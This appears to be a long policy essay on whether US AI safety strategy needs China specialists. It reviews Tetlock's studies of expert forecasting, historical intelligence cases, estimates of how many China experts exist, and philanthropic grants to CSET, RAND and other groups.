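Trump and Xi would probably have announced a dialogue even without the Track 2 meetings, because it suited both of them to show that they could cooperate on something. But the officials who had to fill the agenda would have lacked joint statements showing which dangers scientists on both sides take seriously, and would have had fewer people to call in the other country. The meetings' contribution is modest, and it is important only if the official talks reach the stage where somebody needs those statements or contacts.

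The next delegation lists would show whether they have. Asia Society is watching the Chinese list for Zeng Yi, who runs a government-linked AI safety institute in Beijing and has advised the United Nations. A CAISI evaluator travelling with Bessent would be a similar sign from Washington. People like these could at least settle whether an incident like the one at Hugging Face should prompt a call.

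## How reliable specialists' judgements are

Adding a specialist to a delegation or strategy team is worthwhile only if she judges better than a well-informed generalist. Researchers have tested this mostly by asking experts to predict political events and comparing their predictions with what happened.

### Tetlock's test of political experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began the best-known test of specialists' judgement after sitting on a committee on American-Soviet relations in 1984. According to *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019), famous experts there made confident predictions that contradicted one another. Over almost 20 years, Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. They had more than 12 years' experience on average, and some had access to classified information. He published the results in *Expert Political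 Judgment* (2005).

A typical question asked whether a government would lose ground, hold its position or gain at the next election, and the expert divided ten points among the three outcomes. Gardner and Tetlock (2011), in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, put the total at about 28,000 predictions. The Scholar's Stage's *The Limits of Expertise* (2014) gives 82,361, probably because it counts each outcome's probability separately.

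Collins explains in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that Tetlock scored experts on calibration and discrimination. An expert was well calibrated if the things she called 70% likely happened about 70% of the time. She discriminated well if she gave high probabilities to things that happened and low ones to things that didn't. Tetlock compared the experts with a dart-throwing chimpanzee, represented by giving each of three possible outcomes a probability of one third. Because exactly one of the three always happens, this method is perfectly calibrated without any knowledge of the subject, but it shows no discrimination.

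The average expert did only slightly better than random guessing, and slightly worse than a simple rule that predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models beat everyone. In the Knowledge at Wharton interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock said that when experts were 90% confident, they were right about 70% of the time.

In Tetlock's research on forecasting, experts did no better inside their own fields than outside them. Specialists also overpredicted rare events more often than outsiders did, according to a summary by the investment researchers CXO Advisory. Gardner and Tetlock think extra knowledge stops helping much at about the level of an attentive reader of *The Economist*. Knowledge clearly helped below that level, since Berkeley undergraduates did far worse than the experts. For long-range forecasts, these results support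 teaching every strategist the basics about China but give little support for hiring specialists.

Good and bad forecasters differed in how they thought. Tetlock called the worse group hedgehogs, because they applied one big idea to everything, and the better group foxes, because they drew on many ideas and were less sure of themselves. When events surprised them, foxes changed their minds by about 59% as much as probability theory required, and hedgehogs by 19%. Yet the average of all the hedgehogs' forecasts beat 95% of individual hedgehogs, because their errors partly cancelled out. A strategist who can't tell which China specialist is a fox could therefore ask several who disagree and average their answers.

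The economist Bryan Caplan objects that Tetlock asked only hard questions, and that experts would have looked better if some had been easy. His objection matters here because some of a strategist's questions about China are easy for a specialist. For example, someone who knows the Chinese system can reliably predict that the internet regulator will not order the army to open a data centre.

### Whether amateurs beat intelligence analysts

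People often cite a later tournament as proof that clever amateurs can beat professionals who read secret reports. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) describes how the US intelligence services' research agency paid several teams between 2010 and 2015 to find better ways of combining forecasts. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, trained volunteers, put them in groups and gave extra weight to the best of them, whom it called superforecasters.

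Over the same years, intelligence staff had a prediction market on their classified network, where they traded contracts that paid out points if an event happened. A contract priced at 60% of its payout implied a 60% chance of the event. A 2013 newspaper column reported that the top amateurs had done about 30% better than the analysts.

Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, give the figure as 34.7% over 139 questions. But they say that nobody directly compared superforecasters with analysts. The winning forecasts came from an algorithm that combined superforecasters' predictions with those of many more ordinary volunteers, and the researchers chose it afterwards as the most accurate of the methods they had tried.

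The algorithm seems to explain a good part of the result. In their review, *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, technicalities, Yagudin and Arb (2022) point out that the volunteers did about as well as the analysts when both groups used prediction markets. A plain average of the volunteers' forecasts was notably worse than the analysts' market. One reader of the review added that the analysts may not have been answering questions in their own fields, since an expert on the Horn of Africa could bet on the rouble. The tournament is good evidence for combining many forecasts, but it shows little about how specialists compare with generalists. The reviewers found surprisingly few studies that compare them, and in the best one, forecasters and health professionals did about equally well.

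The strongest evidence in favour of specialists comes from a Canadian intelligence unit. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored 1,514 forecasts from the unit's reports between 2005 and 2011. In 94% of cases, the analysts had put the probability above 50% for an event that happened or below 50% for one that didn't. The paper's data imply that always predicting the more common outcome would have been right about 60% of the time. The forecasts explained 76% of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20% for the best experts in Tetlock's study. Experience also helped. Given one event that happened and one that didn't, senior analysts rated the first as more likely about 95% of the time, and junior analysts about 91%. The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and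 Barnes, 2017), found the same strengths and the same fault in about 2,000 forecasts that analysts had expressed in words.

These analysts wrote their own questions, though, and could avoid the ones they couldn't answer. They rarely looked more than a year ahead. One typical forecast was that two countries were very unlikely to start a war in the next six months, and many newspaper readers might have said the same. Mandel and Barnes didn't test newspaper readers, so their study shows that specialists can forecast well over short periods but doesn't show that generalists can't do the same.

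Analysts also make their accuracy hard to judge when they avoid numbers. In *Comparative Evaluation of the Forecast Accuracy of Analysis Reports*, readers estimated the probabilities implied by the wording of 41 intelligence reports. The reports' apparent accuracy depended heavily on the reader. By one critic's figures, the least accurate reader's score showed two and a half times as much error as the most accurate reader's. Anyone who consults a China specialist should therefore ask for forecasts with a percentage and a date.

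### Which judgements can improve with practice

Psychologists have a fairly good idea of when experience produces skill. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Daniel Kahneman, known for studying bad intuitions, and Gary Klein, known for studying good ones, agree on two conditions: the expert's field must contain regular patterns, and the expert must have had enough chances to learn them. Nurses who care for premature babies can sometimes spot an infection before a blood test detects it, because they have seen many infections and soon learned whether they were right. Long-range political forecasting fails the first condition. Kahneman and Klein illustrate this by asking how the 20th century would have gone if Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been born female, and whether anyone could know.

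They add that most professionals are skilled at some of their tasks and not at others. Auditors, for example, may be good at checking what customers owe a company and much worse at noticing fraud. We should expect the same of China specialists. A specialist has read hundreds of State Council documents, which follow conventions, and later documents show whether she understood the earlier ones. Which commission supervises which ministry is mostly a matter of fact, which she can look up and colleagues can correct. When a new export rule is announced, she learns within weeks how Beijing reacts. This feedback is slower and rarer than a nurse's, and officials may hide their reasons, so she will probably be less skilled at predicting reactions. She gets no useful feedback on her predictions about Chinese politics in 2040.

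Former intelligence staff told Jordan Schneider, who runs the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk, that secret information substantially improves analysis of the next one to three months, but that the advantage fades quickly after three to six months.

The Scholar's Stage gives an example of a question that only specialists can answer: whether the Chinese officers who regularly make belligerent statements in the media speak for the army's leadership. To answer it, one has to know Chinese, the posts the officers hold, and how the army handles the press. An American who read about China in English every day could predict the next decade about as well as the specialists who debate this question, but couldn't take part in the debate. Tetlock himself says that political experts are very good at asking the right questions, imagining possible futures and sketching options. A government needs these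 skills to design an offer that Beijing might accept.

A profession can meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions for developing skill without its members having developed it. An older survey they cite put intelligence analysts among the professions with poor judgement, but the Canadian analysts turned out to have very good judgement. It is plausible that China specialists are good at reading documents and predicting reactions, but this will remain largely unproven until someone tests them.

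### Crises that specialists got right and wrong

Supporters of expertise often cite historical cases. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy doubted that Nikita Khrushchev would remove the Soviet missiles from Cuba unless the United States gave up its own missiles in Turkey. Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow who knew Khrushchev, disagreed. He thought Khrushchev could accept a promise not to invade Cuba, because he could then claim to have saved the island. Kennedy made the promise, and the next day Khrushchev announced that he would withdraw the missiles. Thompson was predicting the immediate reaction of a man he knew, which is the kind of prediction a specialist should do well. But Kennedy had also privately promised to remove the missiles from Turkey, so we can't tell whether the promise not to invade would have been enough.

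A lack of specialists may have done harm in Vietnam. In the early 1950s the State Department pushed out several of its leading China experts after Senator Joseph McCarthy and others blamed them for the Communist victory in China. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary who oversaw the escalation in Vietnam, later wrote that without such experts he had badly misread China's aims. Schneider argued in a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum that if US officials had understood Ho Chi Minh's nationalism and Vietnam's tensions with China, they might have been more conciliatory and avoided the war.

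McNamara had an obvious reason to blame a lack of advisers. The US government also had some of the knowledge it supposedly lacked. In 1964 CIA analysts doubted that losing South Vietnam would quickly bring down the rest of the region, but the president escalated the war anyway.

Schneider's example from 1941 is closer to today's arguments about chips. He suggests that if American officials had understood the rivalry between Japan's army and navy, they could have designed narrower export controls than the ones that led to Pearl Harbor. But the State Department already had experts on the region, and they disagreed, so more specialists would have helped only if officials had known which of them to believe. Joseph Grew, who had been ambassador in Tokyo for nine years, warned in early November that Japan might go to war very suddenly. Stanley Hornbeck, the department's senior adviser on East Asia,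 wrote on 27 November, ten days before Japan attacked, that he would give odds of five to one against war by 15 December.

The best-known failure is that most Soviet specialists did not foresee the collapse of the Soviet Union. Emmanuel Todd, a French demographer rather than a Soviet specialist, predicted it in 1976, partly because Soviet infant mortality was rising. Tetlock found that nobody reliably makes this kind of forecast, 15 years ahead, so the specialists' failure is little evidence of whether they could read *Pravda* or identify who ran the defence ministry. Nor does Todd's success show that demographers are better at forecasting. Menand, in *Everybody's an Expert*, observes that the events leading up to the collapse seem to form a clear line only in hindsight.

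Such cases are weak evidence because people choose them after they know what happened. If ten advisers each answered a yes-or-no question by tossing a coin, there would be a 99.9% chance that at least one was right, so a historian can nearly always find an adviser whom the government should have heeded. Few people write books about ignored specialists who turned out to be wrong. Schneider's examples are all catastrophes that better knowledge might have prevented, and he doesn't count the crises that generalists handled well. Selective examples can also make specialists look worse than they are. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, note that many scholars think critics of American intelligence generalise from a handful of failures, and that nobody can check this because the agencies don't systematically score their estimates. The historical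 cases show that one person's knowledge of a foreign government can matter enormously, but not how often it does.

### Forecasts about Chinese AI

Recent claims about Chinese AI are a slightly fairer sample because they predate the results. Knowledge of China would have prevented some plain mistakes, such as a defence expert's suspicion in 2025 that nobody there was discussing the risks of AI. It was less useful for predicting new developments. Lao Mein, writing from inside China, did not foresee that state-backed laboratories would soon take up safety research, and a firm that specialises in chips understood Huawei's memory shortage but not how the company would get around it. The Institute for Progress, which does not focus mainly on China, came close to predicting that Beijing would protect Huawei from Nvidia. Most of these forecasts lacked probabilities or deadlines, so they can't be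 scored as Tetlock scored his.

A proper test would ask China specialists, generalists and AI systems the same questions about what will happen by a set date, such as whether China will let in more than 100,000 H200 chips by June, or whether the US and Chinese governments will hold another round of their AI dialogue by March. The test would need many questions. If one adviser is right 75% of the time and another 60%, as in the earlier example, the worse adviser has about a one-in-five chance of scoring at least as well as the better one on 20 questions, and about a 1% chance on 100. The US and China sign very few agreements on AI, so most of the questions would have to be about smaller events, such as import approvals and new regulations.

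Running the test would be easier than getting anyone to use the results. The intelligence services' prediction market collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people before its funding ended in 2020. One official whom Samotin and colleagues interviewed estimated that only 10 to 20 finished reports had ever cited it. Of their 25 interviewees, 60% gave answers that pointed to bureaucratic politics. Analysts who have built a career on knowing a subject have little to gain from a public score that might show that a colleague from another department did better.

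### Pressures on China specialists

Even a skilled specialist can be consistently biased. Much of her evidence comes from official documents, which describe what leaders want and may make the government look more coherent than it is. Schneider cites Yuen Yuen Ang, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, who testified to Congress that Chinese leaders often overreach and retreat, and that analysts pay little attention to how the bureaucracy carries out their plans. Someone who had read only the AI Plus plan would know its 2027 target but not whether a city official in Henan was taking it seriously.

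Conversations with officials and engineers could correct this, but they have become harder to arrange. The number of American students in China had been falling since 2010, and Beijing's pandemic rules then kept almost all of them out. Beijing dropped those rules at the end of 2022, but students who missed their years in China will not easily make them up. Hong Kong has also become a less useful place to learn about the mainland. Specialists who lack recent contacts have to rely more on documents and on what China was like when they last lived there.

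Career incentives can push specialists towards either hawkish or conciliatory views. Scholars who need visas or want Chinese officials to keep talking to them have a reason not to offend Beijing, while those who hope for a security clearance or a job in Washington have a reason to sound tough. Schneider notes that defence contractors and the governments of Japan and Taiwan, among others, pay for work at American think tanks, and that their interests could bias the research. Journalists reward confident views, whether hawkish or conciliatory, and Tetlock found that the experts most in demand were more overconfident than their lesser-known colleagues.

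Many of the people who call for more China expertise also supply it. In his post, Schneider openly describes his own career in the field and asks philanthropists to fund more research on China. Brian Tse co-wrote the 2018 careers guide that made China specialists a priority, and later founded Concordia AI, which links Chinese and Western safety researchers. These advocates may still be right, since people who think a skill is important are more likely to learn it, but they are poorly placed to notice decisions that don't need it. Even Schneider, when he wanted the probability of a war between the United States and China, took it from Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts.

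### The same doubts about technical forecasts

If Tetlock's results on expert forecasting count against China specialists, they also count against people who think technology determines strategy, because those people rely on forecasts of AI ten years ahead, which have most of the same problems. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so no forecaster has been able to learn from wrong predictions about one.

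The forecasts are also inconsistent. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers when there would be an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their combined answer was 2047, while a similar survey a year earlier had given 2060. AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation, and the answer was 2116. The two questions describe almost the same event, yet the wording changed the answer by 69 years. *AI 2027* gives a date 20 years before the earlier of the two.

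Detailed scenarios can also distort judgement, because imagining how something might happen makes it seem more likely. Tetlock asked some of his experts whether Canada would break up, then asked them for the probability of each of the many ways it could break up or stay together. The probabilities should have added up to 100%, but they came to 158% on average, and to 209% among the foxes, the more open-minded experts. A scenario like *AI 2027* can help a strategist notice possibilities she had missed, but it is also likely to make her too confident in whatever it describes.

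Technical forecasters have interests too. AI companies and charities that work on AI risk find it easier to raise money if funders think transformative AI is close. A researcher who thought the technology was decades away would probably have chosen another career, so a survey of people in the field leaves out many doubters.

Expertise may still improve forecasts more in machine learning than in politics. technicalities and colleagues suspect this because predicting what a bigger model will do requires some understanding of how models improve with size, though they put only 40% on it. An engineer's advantage, like a China specialist's, should be greatest for present facts and the near future. An engineer can calculate how far a signal travels in ten milliseconds and estimate fairly well how many chips a data centre holds. It is harder to forecast how long AI will take to get from automating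 research to superintelligence, as the very wide range in *AI 2027* shows.

A strategist who gives up on predicting what Beijing will do in 2035 should therefore also become less sure when superintelligence will arrive and whether a six-month lead will decide anything. She is then back in the earlier example, where she could not tell which technical view was right and Beijing's next move affected her choice.

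## How many specialists there are, and what funders have paid for

Averaging specialists' answers requires several specialists. On some subjects that matter to AI safety strategy, the United States may have had only about five outside government in 2022. Nobody has counted them carefully, and the figures people quote are mostly guesses from several years ago.

### Counting the specialists

80,000 Hours guesses that fewer than 1,000 people in the world work full-time on AI governance, and that fewer than 10% of them, or fewer than 100 people, are trying to improve coordination between China and the West. 80,000 Hours has updated its profile since, but the guess dates from October 2021, when it looked at the staff of two organisations, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and the Partnership on AI. Three of their 60 people worked on China. That share, 5%, would imply about 50 people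 worldwide, but with so small a sample the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 14%. The calculation also assumes that the two organisations were typical of the field. It is reasonable evidence that dozens of people did this work in 2021, but it doesn't show how many do now.

The other common figure is about 700, from Schneider's 2022 post. His summary gives this as the number of people in the United States who research any aspect of China for a living outside the government, though he calls them "the 600" a sentence later. Further down, he seems to use 700 for a group that includes academics in other countries. He guesses that there are about 40 people at the most influential Washington think tanks, 50 at government-funded research centres such as RAND, 100 at military universities and 250 academics whose work touches on policy. These guesses add up to only 440, or 540 with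 the people who work on China for companies and political-risk firms.

He based the figure for academics on a programme that had trained about 20 scholars every two years for 15 years. That is about 150 people. He doesn't explain how he got from 150 to 250, but he warns that some of his numbers could be wrong by a factor of two.

His breakdown by subject is more useful than the total. He knew of about five people working on Chinese semiconductor policy, a dozen on how the party's top leaders make decisions, and 20 on the Chinese army, with perhaps five on nuclear policy. A strategist would need these people to judge whether China will allow imports of Nvidia's chips, who could make Chinese companies obey a treaty, or whether China's missiles would survive a first strike. If one of the five semiconductor specialists took a job at the Commerce Department, independent expertise on that subject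 would shrink by a fifth. The semiconductor group has almost certainly grown, because Washington has argued about chips constantly since 2022.

A survey found more growth than Schneider's post suggests. *American International Relations and Security Programs Focused on China* (Berris, Costigan and colleagues, 2021) reports on a December 2020 survey answered by 82 American university centres, think tanks and charities. Over the previous three to five years, 39 had gained staff, 11 had lost staff, and half had bigger budgets. Schneider wrote less than two years later that the flow of researchers into the field had not increased.

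Both could be right if many of the new people were not what he would call specialists. One reviewer of the survey saw a "proliferation of self-identified China experts" who were mainly interested in American policy towards China. Of the programmes, 64 covered foreign policy and only 36 covered Chinese domestic politics, which fits this fairly well. A strategist can probably find plenty of people to ask about Washington's China policy, but may struggle to find someone who can say what a ministry in Beijing will do.

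None of these figures includes intelligence agencies, which don't publish theirs. A former CIA analyst told Schneider that the agencies' worst problem was that too many of the people working on China had no background in it, because demand for analysis had grown faster than the agencies could hire and train.

It is also unclear how many specialists would be enough. In 1977 Michel Oksenberg, the China expert on the National Security Council, wanted the government to have 25 to 35 first-rate intelligence analysts on China within 15 to 20 years. In 2018, 80,000 Hours hoped for about ten people with good knowledge of China in its own movement. By either standard, a few dozen people could be enough for AI safety strategy if they covered the right subjects. The main shortage is probably of people who understand both China and AI, and no published count separates them from other specialists.

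### Fewer students in China, and few jobs when they return

The newest evidence is about potential specialists. *America's China Talent Challenge* (2026), a report by the US-China Education Trust (USCET), a charity in Washington, estimates that fewer than 2,000 Americans a year now study in China, down from 11,000 in 2019. Most are undergraduates on short programmes. USCET expects a critical shortage of specialists with experience of the country within a decade, as current ones retire.

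The fall in student numbers is well documented. Camp, in *Where Will the Next Generation of China Hands Come From?*, reports that the American ambassador's staff contacted Chinese universities before he left Beijing in January 2025 and counted 1,104 American students. The number had dropped to about 350 during the pandemic, according to Xu (2026) in *US policies fuel critical shortage of China experts*, an article in the state newspaper China Daily. The shortage of specialists, however, is a forecast, and USCET's report doesn't give their number or ages. The US Embassy in Beijing paid for the report, and most of USCET's working group have made their careers in China studies or China policy.

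Several federal programmes, including the Fulbright fellowships and the Peace Corps, stopped sending Americans to China during the pandemic and have not resumed. USCET says the same of the Boren fellowships, so the government has recently provided little funding for applicants who want to study in China, despite its stated preference for them. Many students also stay away because they think time in China would stop them getting a security clearance, although Matthew Pottinger, who had spent seven years as a journalist in Beijing, became deputy national security adviser in 2019.

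Sending more students would not be enough, because there may be too few jobs for them. Schneider estimated in 2022 that think tanks and similar employers had only about 25 full-time openings a year for China analysts under 26. Even if only one in 20 of today's 2,000 students learned the language well and wanted such a job, each opening would have four candidates. Most would first need an expensive master's degree, then at least six months as an intern. Schneider thinks those who persist come disproportionately from wealthy families.

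A reviewer of his post, who had spent almost a decade in junior and mid-level jobs at a leading think tank, doubted that bigger grants would help. The reviewer wrote that think tanks would rather spend the money on senior scholars and research trips, and that some senior scholars see junior staff as a distraction. A funder who wants more young analysts would therefore have to pay for their jobs directly and choose think tanks that train people well.

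Government agencies told USCET that they were struggling to recruit people who know China, partly because applicants worried about clearances. Clearer guidance on what disqualifies a candidate from a clearance might help these agencies more than another scholarship, and it would cost almost nothing.

### Where the philanthropic money went

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, has been the largest funder of AI policy work among philanthropists worried about catastrophic risk. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its biggest grant in this area created CSET and was worth $55 million over five years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2019). That is $11 million a year, about a sixth of what Schneider later guessed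 his 700 researchers earned in total. Good Ventures records another $8 million in January 2021, and that August Open Philanthropy added $38.9 million over three years, for a total of almost $102 million.

In July 2022, CNAS received about $5.1 million over three years for work on AI policy (Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security — Work on AI Governance* (2022)). It later estimated the extent of chip smuggling and proposed ways to stop it.

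Jason Matheny, CSET's first director, left for the Biden White House in 2021 and became president of RAND the next year. Open Philanthropy then began giving RAND money for him to spend as he chose. He used the first $5.5 million for a technology policy training programme and a research fund (Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* (2023)). Another $10.5 million in October paid for the same two programmes, RAND's graduate school and a new centre for China studies (Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023)). Open Philanthropy lists three later gifts worth $13.5 million. In May 2025 Matheny received another $2.5 million to spend, again partly for the China centre (Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* (2025)).

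Grants aimed more directly at China have been much smaller. Longterm Wiki's *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace — AI Governance Research (2022)*, which copies funders' records, lists $597,717 over two years for Matt Sheehan's project on international AI governance at the Carnegie Endowment. Sheehan now co-directs Carnegie's China AI Initiative, which brings Americans and Chinese together and tries to build a community of analysts who understand Chinese AI.

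Open Philanthropy gave $1.17 million to the Safe AI Forum, which runs the International Dialogues on AI Safety (*Safe AI Forum — Operating Expenses*). It also gave CNAS $101,187 for a working group of American, Russian, Chinese and European experts on the dangers of military AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money mainly for Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave $10,000 in 2022 to the Oxford China Policy Lab, a student-founded group at the university (Longterm Wiki's *General Support of Oxford China Policy Lab*).

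| Purpose | Recipient and dates | Recorded sum | What the record leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| American security institutions | CSET, 2019–2021 | $101.9 million | How much paid for work on China |
| | CNAS, 2022 | $5.1 million | How much paid for work on China |
| | RAND, 2023–2024 | $14.0 million | How much paid for work on China |
| Security institutions and China analysis together | RAND, 2023–2025 | $18.0 million | The China centre's share, and whether the 2024 gift helped to fund it |
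| China analysis | Carnegie Endowment, 2022 | $0.6 million | How much of the project was about China |
| | Oxford China Policy Lab, 2022 | $0.01 million | Nothing important |
| Contact with Chinese experts | Safe AI Forum | $1.2 million | How much paid for the dialogues |
| | CNAS working group | $0.1 million | Nothing important |
| Work inside China | None of these grants | – | Other funders' grants |

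The grants come to about $141 million, of which 86% went to American security institutions for purposes that don't mention China. That share exaggerates the neglect of China, because CSET has produced a great deal of China analysis and had translated more than 100 Chinese policy documents by 2022. If it spent only a fifth of its money on such work, that would be about $20 million, more than all three RAND gifts in the mixed row. Undercounting of this kind is less likely to explain the much smaller sums for contact with Chinese experts.

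General grants to AI governance groups also fund some work on China. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which works on compute governance and international governance, received $11.5 million over two years (Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)*). GovAI, where Qian studies Chinese AI, received $2.8 million in June 2025, partly to train newcomers to the field (Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* (2025)). Neither record gives the share for China. If GovAI still had one person in 20 working on China, as 80,000 Hours found in 2021, a proportional share of its grant would be about $140,000.

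The table leaves out other philanthropists who fund AI policy, such as Longview Philanthropy and Founders Pledge, so its sums are minimums. One or two private donors could easily have doubled the amount given for contact with Chinese experts. Universities also have their own money. Stanford HAI's *New Stanford Grants Tackle AI's Impact on Global Security and Geopolitics* (2026) announces grants for several projects, including one on competition between the United States and China.

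Some grants look small even by their funder's standards. By 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund was distributing about $34 million a year, 86% of it for AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. It supported 89 organisations with an average of about $380,000 each, so the $10,000 the Oxford group received three years earlier was about a fortieth of the 2025 average.

Technical research does not appear to have taken the money that might have gone to China specialists, based on a rough check of one list of grants. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, a list from early 2025, gives amounts for 24 grants worth $27.9 million. Judging by their titles, eight grants worth $14.1 million were for policy and governance, and nine worth $4.8 million were for technical safety research or training. Most of the rest was for measuring and forecasting AI progress. No title mentions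 China, and the closest is a project on chip export controls that received $240,597, less than 1% of the total.

Among the listed grants, policy work received nearly three times as much as technical research, and almost none of that money was obviously for work on China. The list covers only a few months and leaves out most of Open Philanthropy's grants, so it can't show how the funder divides its budget over several years.

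### What the largest funder wanted

Open Philanthropy made its first CSET grant because it expected governments to make important decisions about AI, and thought that whether those decisions helped or harmed would depend on how well informed officials were. It worried that people in national security and foreign policy were too focused on technological superiority, which does nothing to prevent accidents and can make an arms race worse. It hoped that advisers these officials respected could persuade them to take such dangers seriously. Its detailed explanation of the grant did not give China as a reason.

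This explains why the money went to Washington. An organisation trying to change how American officials think needs people who have worked with them, and CSET had several besides Matheny. William Hannas had been the CIA's main open-source analyst of Chinese science and technology, and had taught Chinese at Georgetown. Michael Sulmeyer had worked on cyber policy and arms control at the Pentagon. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, then lived in Beijing studying Chinese AI. Of the eight people Open Philanthropy named, two knew China well and at least five had held security jobs in the government.

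Schneider gives another reason to fund think tanks rather than leave the subject to intelligence agencies. He cites a 2014 study of more than 200 senior American foreign-policy officials, who considered newspapers about as useful as classified information. Journalists get many of their ideas about China from academics and think tanks, so outside specialists can reach officials who never read their reports.

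Open Philanthropy also relied heavily on Matheny's judgement. It said in 2019 that it would have to reconsider its support for CSET if he left. When he did, it continued to fund CSET and later funded RAND too. About $95 million of the $141 million in the table went to institutions he was leading when they received the money.

Open Philanthropy listed other reservations, including that the grant might come too early for anyone to give useful advice, and that drawing officials' attention to AI could lead to premature and harmful regulation. It knowingly took a risk with the large sum, because it accepts that many of its grants will achieve little in the hope that a few will achieve a lot.

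### Why so little money reaches China

Schneider's estimates, which he calls hunches, suggest that grants inside China could achieve something, although funders may avoid them because they think otherwise. He put the chance that Western-funded research can influence how other countries treat China at 80–90%, the chance that more money would improve that research at 75–90%, and the chance that better treatment of China would materially reduce catastrophic risk at 40–60%. If all three have to be true, the overall chance is 24–49%. He put the chance that Western-funded research could reduce the risk by influencing Beijing's own policy directly at 20–40%, which is not much lower. Yet he set aside the possibility that American effective altruist donors could pay scholars in mainland China for research aimed at changing government policy there.

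Law is part of the explanation. Since 2017, a foreign charity that wants an office in China has had to register with the police and find an official Chinese sponsor. A temporary project requires a Chinese partner, which has to report it to the authorities. Berris and colleagues cite this law as one reason exchanges have become harder. In the United States, Coefficient Giving invited applications from anywhere for its latest call for AI governance projects, which included international coordination and closed in January 2026. But it warned that charities outside the United States might need extra checks, according to a listing of the call (*Request for Proposals*).

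Politics probably matters more than paperwork. Respondents to the 2020 survey said that people with balanced views on China risked accusations of being too friendly to it. Since then, some American states have severely restricted contact with China, and a few public universities have cancelled study trips or stopped buying Chinese books and datasets. A grant to a laboratory in Beijing could damage the reputation of a funder whose main purpose is to influence Washington, and could endanger the people who accept it. Chinese officials would notice that the same donor funds RAND, which works for the Pentagon, and might reasonably wonder why it is funding a Chinese scientist.

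Contact with Chinese experts has continued through all this because it is inexpensive. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) argues that joint research on AI governance intensified during Trump's second term, even as policy cooperation between the governments broke down. For example, a dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University produced a glossary of AI terms. Agreeing on what *anquan* means in a particular context costs far less than running a think tank, and both governments could use the result.

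### Objections to this way of buying expertise

Critics of these networks object that one donor, Open Philanthropy, pays for too much of the advice Washington gets about AI. Much of the evidence is in the funder's own records. One official there, Luke Muehlhauser, investigated the two largest CSET grants and recommended at least two of the gifts to RAND. Toner moved from Open Philanthropy to CSET. Open Philanthropy described Matheny as broadly sharing its interest in doing as much good as possible at the lowest cost. People this close may not notice each other's mistakes, and a researcher who hopes for another grant has a reason not to contradict the person who recommends it.

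The best reply is that think tanks' usual donors are worse. On the main think tanks' donor lists, Schneider found that the only defence contractors consistently giving more than $500,000 were Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, which sell weapons. Foreign governments and other companies usually gave less than $250,000 at a time, for a year or less. Researchers who depend on such grants spend much of their time raising more money. A five-year grant lets them publish something unwelcome without losing their jobs within months, though it doesn't protect them when the grant comes up for renewal.

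Depending on a few rich donors is risky in other ways. Schneider's 2022 post named two possible sources of American effective altruist money: Open Philanthropy and FTX, a cryptocurrency company that collapsed a few months later.

People who think the race itself is the main danger complain instead that CSET may have strengthened the attitude its funder wanted to correct. Open Philanthropy created CSET partly because officials cared too much about staying ahead, but the debates that Schneider says CSET transformed include the one on semiconductor export controls, which are meant to keep China behind. A defender could answer that Washington was already restricting sales to Huawei in 2019 and would probably have controlled AI chips anyway, perhaps less carefully. If the controls have lengthened the American lead, they may also have made it safer for the United States to slow down. CSET's influence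 is hard to judge, because Schneider's evidence is mainly what congressional staff told him and bills that CSET's work inspired.

Berris and colleagues worry more broadly that Americans inside and outside universities increasingly see China only as a security problem. Paying for China analysis mostly through security institutions could make this worse. An analyst at such an institution learns which arguments succeed at the Pentagon and has little reason to study a provincial official who ignores the AI Plus plan. But these institutions also advise the people who make the decisions, and even an excellent study of provincial government is of little use to a strategist if nobody in power reads it.

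The criticism can also do practical harm. After CAISI's new director lost his job for having worked at Anthropic, a young analyst might well worry that a fellowship funded by an AI safety donor could end a government career. Funders can reduce this risk by supporting institutions that have many other donors. RAND is a better choice than CSET was in 2019, when Open Philanthropy provided almost all of CSET's money.

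### What two years can teach, and what takes longer

Schneider says that Saif Khan, a former lawyer with a physics degree, knew more about American semiconductor policy than anyone else after only two years at CSET. Remco Zwetsloot, a political scientist, did the same for skilled immigration. Schneider credits CSET, which gave them time, colleagues to learn from and data that other researchers couldn't afford, rather than unusual talent. He estimates that some CSET reports cost more than $750,000, while think tanks usually spend $100,000 to $200,000.

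These examples are convincing but limited, and Schneider chose them because they succeeded. He says that about a dozen others, out of more than 30 analysts, benefited in the same way. But neither Khan's subject nor Zwetsloot's required much Chinese. The American rules on chips and most of the important information about the companies in the supply chain are in English. A clever outsider could learn both subjects from documents and interviews without leaving Washington.

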